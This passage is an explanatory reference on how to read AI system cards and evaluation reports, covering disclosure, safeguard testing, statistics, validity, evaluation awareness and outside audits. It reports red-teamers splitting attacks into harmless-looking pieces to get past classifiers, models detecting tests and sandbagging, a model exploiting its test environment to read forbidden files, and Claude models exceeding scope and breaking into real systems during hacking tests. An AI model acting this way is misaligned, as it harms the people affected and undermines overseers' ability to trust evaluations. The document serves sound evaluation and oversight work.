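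Secrecy is often justified, since a full set of bioweapons questions could help people who want to build such weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of disclosure for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. If publication is safe, researchers release everything needed to rerun the test, and the claim gets ordinary scientific weight. If publication is risky, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the claim gets strong but qualified weight. If even confidential review is impossible, researchers may mention the result as context, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

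The proposal is for conference papers, but readers can also apply it to system cards. Anthropic had outside help with the CB-2 tests. For example, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the RNA results. But as far as the public record shows, no outsider checked the expert ratings or Anthropic's conclusion from them. Under the Oxford rules, that conclusion would probably count only as context until an outsider checked it.

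### What the reports of 2025 left out

In their earlier reports, the companies often didn't explain how they got from results to conclusions. For example, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities because it did not yet consistently or completely help users past the key bottlenecks. The report compared the model's scores on six tests with those of older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the results looked more troubling. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of one test. DeepMind's conclusion may still have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than building a weapon. But readers needed to know why expert-level scores were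 compatible with safety, and what scores would not have been.

Reed and colleagues checked this report and those for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, a checklist of what a report should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and then all three researchers settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment. One of the three, McCaslin, had led the work on STREAM, so the researchers were partly applying their own standard.

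Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report on some test. The best result on any single test was 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The companies could therefore have improved a good deal just by copying each other. None of the three reports met any of the remaining seven criteria. For example, no report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities (elicitation), or a description of a specific result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

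A small omission can hide a difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which makes the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

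Like the scores for model cards, STREAM scores measure disclosure, not whether the conclusions are right. Reed and colleagues also chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a broader and later assessment, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged only 40 points out of 100 and none adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

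Some reporting has improved since. Anthropic's September card gives the average expert score on the same virology test (0.221, against 0.58 for Mythos 5.1) and reports that Anthropic had updated the test's software. The update reversed the order of two models: Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the new. Seeing both pairs of scores helps readers understand why Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

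### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards prevent it"

In early 2025, the companies usually argued that their models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. OpenAI's report on o3 described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but still below the company's "High" threshold. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its new model as able to help with known weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

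The argument is now that safeguards stop people from using the capability. Anthropic notes that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time assessing whether the model has crossed it. This is sensible in one respect, because a company that assumes its model has the capability doesn't have to make the difficult case that tests rule it out. But tests of what the model can do don't show that the safeguards work.

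To show that a model can't do something, testers switch off its safeguards and try hard to make it succeed. Showing that the safeguards work requires leaving them on and trying hard to get past them. A buyer or regulator needs the first result to judge how much damage would follow if the safeguards failed, and the second to judge what an ordinary user could do.

Anthropic's hacking tests show the difference. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The setup left out some of the browser's defences, so this doesn't mean the model could break into 98% of real computers. Fable 5.1 adds classifiers that look for dangerous requests. When they detect one, most of Anthropic's interfaces pass it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the classifiers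 fired consistently on all these hacking tests and concluded that Fable 5.1 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8, so it published no separate capability scores for Fable 5.1.

That inference is reasonable for undisguised requests, but real attackers will disguise theirs. So Anthropic also hired outside testers to try to get around the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, and in four of those they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable. If so, Fable gave the testers little extra help in those four sessions, but the card presents this as an expectation,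 not a test result.

Safeguards also face repeated attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes n of them succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a safeguard that stops 99.9% of them would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance of a failure, or may keep running into the same effective block, which lowers it. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in one of its tests on Astra, which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series. But OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, while it kept the protections for under-18s in place when it tested the model's behaviour with teenagers. Readers of the Astra card therefore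 have to check the setup in each section before they compare any two numbers.

A claim about safeguards also goes out of date faster than one about the model. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had loosened the biology safeguards by August 7 (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology questions that the system passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The update was probably good for users, since the old safeguards had caught many everyday health questions, but it left the June card's description of the safeguards out of date. Such a claim also depends on Anthropic keeping the model's parameters secret, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

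### What the law requires developers to publish

Release cards are no longer purely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model of this size, they must publish a report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law explicitly allows developers to put all this in a system card or model card. They may redact parts to protect trade secrets or public safety.

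SB 53 also forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The large ones also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This makes a card somewhat better evidence than it used to be, because the developer can now be penalized for lying. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That probably protects most honest misjudgments, and whether a model is "close to replacing a specialist" is largely a matter of judgment. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A false statement about how often the insurer's assistant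 gets deadlines right would fall outside these rules, though ordinary law on misleading advertising might cover it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers. The state's attorney general will be able to sue them for false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

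In the EU, the detailed evidence goes mainly to the regulator, though buyers may still benefit from it. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They agree to publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce such risks. Signing is voluntary, and the Code has no fines of its own. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering an official request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

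### The case for long cards

Few people read system cards from beginning to end. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of Anthropic's June card, skips various parts because the card has 319 pages. A buyer with a week to decide might understandably conclude that laboratories overwhelm their readers with material.

But most of the criticisms of the CB-2 finding are possible only because Anthropic published so much detail. A two-page summary would have left out the chemist who gave the model a zero and the fact that the experts used an earlier version. The September card also reports many unflattering results. Without extra instructions, Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests worse than the previous four models in the comparison. Under pressure, it was less honest than recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to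 reach.

Long cards also include details that developers can correct in public. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed charts in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. Nobody could have found or corrected such errors in a card that said only that the model had performed well.

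A long system card is useful, as long as readers don't treat its length as evidence for its conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of the most cooperative current disclosure, with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the claims that mattered most for safety.

### Products built on someone else's model

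Suppose the insurer's vendor has built its assistant on Fable 5.1 and forwards Anthropic's card with the 99.53% highlighted. Anthropic got that figure on claude.ai, with a nearly final version of its own instructions to the model. The figure was 94.67% through the programming interface that other companies use, with no such instructions. Replies failed about eleven times as often there, 5.33% of the time instead of 0.47%. The vendor's assistant has its own instructions, so neither figure applies to it. Its rate might be better or worse than both, and only a test of the assistant would show which.

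The card is even less relevant to the rest of the product, because Anthropic didn't test the vendor's search of the policy library, its filters or its rules for passing a customer to a human. Some questions may also go to a different model, depending on the interface. Fable 5's original safeguards sometimes passed everyday questions about lab results and symptoms to a weaker model, and a health insurer's customers often ask such questions. The vendor should be able to explain what its product does when this happens.

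The card is still useful for deciding what to test. Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. An assistant built on Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1, may therefore be more likely to guess a deadline. The insurer should include some test questions that its policy library can't answer and count how often the assistant declines to answer them.

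## What can an evaluation report show from a test?

Suppose the insurer writes 200 test questions, and the assistant answers 180 of them correctly. The 90% score could be partly luck, and another team that repeats the test might get a different score. The questions might also have little in common with what customers ask. Readers of an evaluation report can judge these problems only if the testers wrote down what they did.

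### What a score needs beside it

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It advises testers to record the model version and provider and to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with details on the AI Research Center's list, such as the prompts and the scoring rule. The table shows how such details can change a score.

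| What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Two providers may run the same model with different limits, or in a compressed form |
| Test questions and their version | The model may have met older questions in its training data |
| Prompts | An unclear instruction can make a capable model fail |
| Settings | More reasoning effort usually raises the score |
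| Tools and safeguards | A model with web access may look up the answers, and a filter may block correct ones |
| Scoring rule and grader | A lenient grader passes vague answers |
| Exclusions | If the insurer drops ten questions that timed out, 180 of 200 becomes 180 of 190, or 95% |
| Date | A provider may change what it runs under the same product name |

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and gets three independent attempts at each. It scores about 97% if one correct attempt is enough, 70% if the testers average the attempts, and 34% if all three must be correct. Counting any correct attempt is useful for measuring what a model can do at its best. The insurer needs the average because its customers will mostly ask once.

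A report should also explain how the testers arrived at their prompts and settings. If they try 30 prompts on the same 200 questions and report the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

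These details are as useful to buyers as to testers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice about its draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST invited comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as technical staff.

### How much of the score could be luck?

Even if the assistant never changes, another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how large this effect is. The usual formula is

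interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For 180 correct answers out of 200, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about 4.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 86% to 94%. If the insurer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's true rate. At 10,000 questions a month, this interval allows for anything from about 600 to 1,400 wrong answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If the insurer tunes its prompts on 150 of the questions and scores only the other 50, a result of 90% has a margin of about 8 points.

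The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample of those the assistant will face, that the results are independent, and that the sample includes a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. In real tests, the results are often not independent. If the insurer writes ten questions about each of 20 policies, one confusing policy may cause several errors, and the interval should then be wider than the one the formula gives.

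The width of the interval also depends on which questions the claim covers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. NIST compared 22 language models and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population. The insurer cares about generalized accuracy, since its customers won't ask the same 200 questions.

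Small leads over a rival are even less certain. If another assistant scores 87% on a separate set of 200 questions, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the rival could easily be just as good. Giving both assistants the same questions and comparing them question by question usually narrows the margin. Many researchers don't report a margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

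The formula breaks down when a test finds no failures. Suppose the assistant never reveals another customer's data in 300 test conversations. With a failure rate of zero, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the insurer could be certain. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very surprising. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

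(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 conversations the limit is about 1%, or 1,000 leaks in 100,000 conversations. The real rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 1% at this level of confidence. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 conversations without a leak.

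The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real conversations, and that the grader catches every failure. A grader who misses half the leaks doubles the limit to 2%. If the 300 conversations are slight variations on ten scripts, the insurer may have learned little more than it would from ten trials, which would put the limit at about 26%. The rule also doesn't cover people who deliberately try to extract data, unless the test includes them in realistic numbers.

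### Would anyone else get the same result?

An interval around a score accounts only for sampling variation. The score may also depend on choices that the testers did not report. To find out how often testers leave out such choices, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined leaderboards, test logs and other public sources into one database. Its list of what a report should contain is based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with practitioners. By June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, then flagged missing settings and conflicting scores.

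Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in a database lacked at least one field from a minimal list needed to rerun the test. For most tests, the list has only two fields: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of its output. Tests of agents also need a plan and limits for the run, and none of the results for agents had them. Since the list doesn't include the prompt, some of the other 3.5% probably can't be repeated exactly either. But the testers may still have a record of a setting that is missing from the database. They may have published it in an appendix, or they may share it on request.

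Most scores also come from only one source. In 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Among the remaining 900 or so pairs, Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

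There are several reasons not to read 51.9% as the share of scores that are wrong. When Reuel and colleagues counted all the multi-party pairs, only 7.2% had a conflict, probably because most of these pairs had no metric that two organisations had both scored. The threshold also isn't adjusted for chance, and on a test of 30 questions, two changed answers move the score by almost 7 points. Some conflicts may come from the matching software, which matched only 77.4% of a sample of 200 names to the right benchmark, though it was more accurate for models (98.3%). In one apparent conflict, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may have tested different models.

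The database covers only language models, over-represents English-language tests and the largest models, and contains only results that people contributed or that software could collect. It would not include a private report from the insurer's vendor, which might be better or worse than the public ones. Still, these limits are unlikely to account for the main finding. A reader of public scores usually can't rerun the test and has no second result to compare with the first.

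The insurer can avoid some of this trouble by asking the vendor for its logs and rerunning 50 of the questions. If the scores match, the vendor probably reported its result honestly and completely. But matching scores don't show that the questions were the right ones, because a flawed test can give the same misleading result every time.

### Does the test measure what the claim is about?

A test is valid for a claim if its result depends on what the claim describes. The International Network distinguishes construct validity, whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, from external validity, whether the results carry over to real conditions. An exam on insurance law might measure knowledge of that law very well but would be a weak test of whether the assistant helps customers meet their deadlines, since customers may leave out a crucial date or misread a correct answer.

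A trial in biology shows how large the gap can be. By 2025, many people worried that a novice could learn to make a virus with the help of a model that matched experts on written laboratory tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless substitute for a dangerous virus and got no instructions beyond the goals. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

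The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Hong and colleagues had chosen models that did well on written biology tests, but those models did not give participants a clear advantage in the lab.

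They suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two in five of the people who had models never uploaded an image, though a photo can help diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

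But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Only nine people succeeded, and the estimated success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. There were also signs of modest help. People with models succeeded at growing cells more often (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance) and about six days sooner, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

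The trial also differed from the real threat in several ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and split the process into separate tasks. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. Some of these conditions made success easier and others made it harder.

The result covers the models that participants used between June and August 2025, mainly Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Randomisation makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it doesn't justify applying the result to models that nobody in the trial used. A newer model may give the correct DNA sequence where an older one failed, and people may have become better at using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier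 models.

Newer studies don't fill this gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But these were computer tasks, such as analysing data, so the result doesn't show how much a current model would help someone with lab work. The larger effect might come from better models or from easier tasks.

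Tests of real outcomes take so long that they tend to cover older models. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. A buyer therefore often has to choose between strong evidence about an old model and weaker evidence about the one on offer. The insurer can sometimes avoid this choice by running a small trial of its own. For example, it could spend a month randomly sending half of its customers to the assistant and half to the existing help page, then compare how many in each group file a complete claim on time.

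### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with realistic questions can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects that someone is watching. It might also hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging, or take a reckless action because it has worked out that the situation is simulated.

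Models can now tell tests from real use fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which was which. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. Part of this ability may come from recognising writing styles, since 11.25% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. The study measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about this unprompted or act on it.

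Evidence on whether models act differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a test in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests, and a model might avoid those anyway. Suspicion also didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct but poured anyway after guessing that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

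Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested give better evidence about cause and effect, but their results conflict. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. Schoen and colleagues made similar changes and found that the rate of covert actions changed. In other work, adjusting models' internal signals shifted their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions, depending on the model.

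A reader therefore can't apply a standard correction to a safety score, because the size of the error depends on how often the model suspected a test and how much this changed its behaviour. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 39% of episodes when it doesn't suspect a test and in 24% when it does, and that the suspicion itself causes the difference. If it never suspects a test with real users, they would face the 39% rate. Testers would report 37.5% if the model suspected a test in one episode out of ten, and 24% if it suspected one in every episode.

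The International Network advises testers to report when a model says it suspects it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the results. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such statement doesn't show whether the model recognised the test. Developers can also inspect a model's internal workings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Testers may also decline to give a result, which is sometimes the most informative outcome. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned that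 it was being tested.

This is probably a smaller problem for the insurer, because a question about a claims deadline looks less like a test of the model's character. The insurer can reduce the risk further by testing with real past questions.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If a model completes a task under fair conditions, it can do that task. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

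In one computer security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws known as buffer overflows. Researchers on another project then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software and tools a model uses to work on a task. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Readers who treated the first result as a measure of what the model could do would have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

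A confidence interval would not have helped that reader, because it covers only random variation within one test setup. Running the original test a thousand times would have given a very precise estimate of about 5%, but that estimate still would not have accounted for a method nobody had tried yet.

Successes need some checking too. The International Network lists ways models can score well without solving the task, such as searching for the answers online, disabling checks that fail or finding a solution file left in the test environment. A model may also have memorised the questions in training. Testers can usually detect these false successes by reading the transcripts and trying new questions. False failures are harder to detect because a transcript doesn't show what the model would have done with better tools.

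A single success shows that the model can do something, but not how reliably. For a dangerous skill, that is enough to raise concern, since an attacker may need only one success. The insurer needs to know how often the assistant gets deadlines right, which requires a representative sample of questions rather than an impressive demonstration by the vendor.

Defenders of safety testing can fairly reply that if skilled teams spend months trying to get a model to do something dangerous and never succeed, this is some evidence that it can't. The ratio from the beginning of this reference shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and that a model without the skill always fails the test. If weak elicitation would miss the skill half the time, the model's failure lowers the probability to 33%. If thorough elicitation would miss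 it only one time in 20, the model's failure lowers the probability to about 5%.

Repeated failures to find a skill are much weaker evidence that a model lacks it when the tests share the same weaknesses. If a model had the skill and ten tests each independently missed it half the time, all ten would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But ten teams that use the same scaffold are likely to fail for the same reason, so together they may add little to the first team's result. Failures are more convincing when the teams used different methods, fine-tuned the model on the task, switched off its safeguards and found that further effort had stopped raising the score. Testers could also estimate how often they miss skills by training another model to hide a known skill and checking whether they can recover it.

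A reader can judge what a model's failure on a test means only if the report describes the elicitation. None of the three 2025 reports that Reed and colleagues checked against STREAM described it in full. The International Network asks testers to record each change they made, why they made it and how it affected the results, including the settings they discarded. Without that record, a sentence such as "The model did not show this capability" is very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

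Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests could in principle assess whether people can misuse an existing model, provided that the testers are better than any likely attacker at drawing out its abilities. Testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training or the ability to fine-tune the model. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. Testers are also more likely to outdo an amateur than a government with a large budget.

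Barnett and Thiergart are more sceptical that testing can put an upper bound on the abilities of a model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out, or fail a test on purpose. Fine-tuning may reveal a hidden skill if humans can supply examples of success, which they can't do for a skill no human has. They therefore regard the lack of an upper bound as a fundamental limit of current testing that more effort won't remove.

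Failed attempts to get a model to use a skill cannot prove that it lacks the skill, but varied and well-recorded failures do make it less likely that the model has it, and by a useful amount when the claim is narrow. A test can support the claim that "five specialists with fine-tuning access and three months could not get this version to do the task." The claim that "the model cannot do the task" is much broader, and someone with a new scaffold may soon disprove it.

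## Does a report prove more when an outsider writes it?

When developers test their own models, they decide when they have tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous skill, and they usually want to release the model. Outsiders have less reason to stop early, so if they fail to find the skill, that should be stronger evidence that the model lacks it. But a vendor can call a model "independently tested" whether a government laboratory had weeks to test it or a contractor was paid to answer one narrow question about it.

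Readers often can't tell which they are looking at. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant more access, they typically do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

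### Five kinds of outside review

In outside red-teaming, people from another organisation attack a model or its safeguards, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1. A commissioned evaluation answers a paying client's question. In academic replication, researchers repeat a published test to see whether they get the same result. Government institutes use public money to test models. An auditor compares a company's claims and conduct with stated criteria, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. Contracts vary, but the usual pattern is roughly as follows.

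| Kind of review | Who chooses the question | Who pays | Usual access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teaming | The developer, though the testers choose the attacks | The developer | The product or an unreleased model, for a limited time | Usually the developer |
| Commissioned evaluation | The client | The client | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the client |
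| Academic replication | The researchers | Universities and grants | What the public can get | The researchers |
| Government testing | The institute | Taxpayers | Often more than the public gets, by agreement | Usually the institute |
| Audit | A law, a standard or a contract | Usually the audited company | Internal records and staff | The contract or the law |

Whoever chooses what a test covers can leave out awkward questions. If the insurer's vendor hires a laboratory to test whether the assistant writes clear letters, the report may be honest and accurate and still contain nothing about deadlines. Testers who choose their own questions can also follow up on unexpected results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out to measure Claude Mythos 5's hacking skill with an exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's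 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute then published a report about the model's conduct.

The institute deliberately allowed internet access in that test, which was its standard practice then but no longer is, and the test ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on general releases. The result therefore does not mean that 21% of ordinary sessions go wrong. An outsider's setup needs as much scrutiny as a developer's. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that one outside partner built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

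Payment from the developer mostly makes an evaluator's favourable findings less credible. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to soften criticism but hardly any reason to invent it, just as a developer has hardly any reason to invent flaws in its own model. Researchers who don't depend on the developer also have incentives, since a surprising failure is easier to publish than a confirmation of the developer's claims.

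Access limits what an outsider can conclude. Someone with only the public product can show that it fails, but usually can't tell whether the model or a filter caused the failure. Someone with internal records can check whether the company did what it claimed. Preparing those records can uncover problems even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three of the four break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

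A favourable outside review proves less if the vendor ordered several and published only the best. Suppose outside reviewers give a favourable verdict on 80% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones. If a vendor orders one review and the verdict is favourable, a buyer who was 50% confident that the product is safe should become about 73% confident. The vendor's right to suppress the report doesn't change this figure, because the vendor would have published a favourable verdict anyway. But buyers won't see unfavourable reports, and an evaluator who knows that the client can block publication may write more gently. If the vendor orders five reviews and the verdicts are independent, an unsafe product will get at least one favourable verdict about 83% of the time, and a safe one almost always will. A buyer who sees only the best report should then be only about 55% confident.

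### What audit cards ask evaluators to disclose

Readers can reason this way only if the evaluators disclose the arrangements. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard way to report them, either in a separate document or as part of a model card or system card. They drew the contents from 25 earlier papers and refined them through interviews with experts. They recommend that evaluators cover six features and, throughout the report, justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

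Staufer and colleagues then checked 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outsiders. They scored each feature 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none.

| Feature | What evaluators should disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and goal of the test, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
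| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What they could examine, with or without safeguards, and their time, funding and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How they were selected and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review of the methods, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

The reports were weakest on access and integrity, which readers need to know about to tell one kind of outside review from another. Twelve of the 20 reports gave some account of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described the evaluators' background, such as their record of earlier evaluations.

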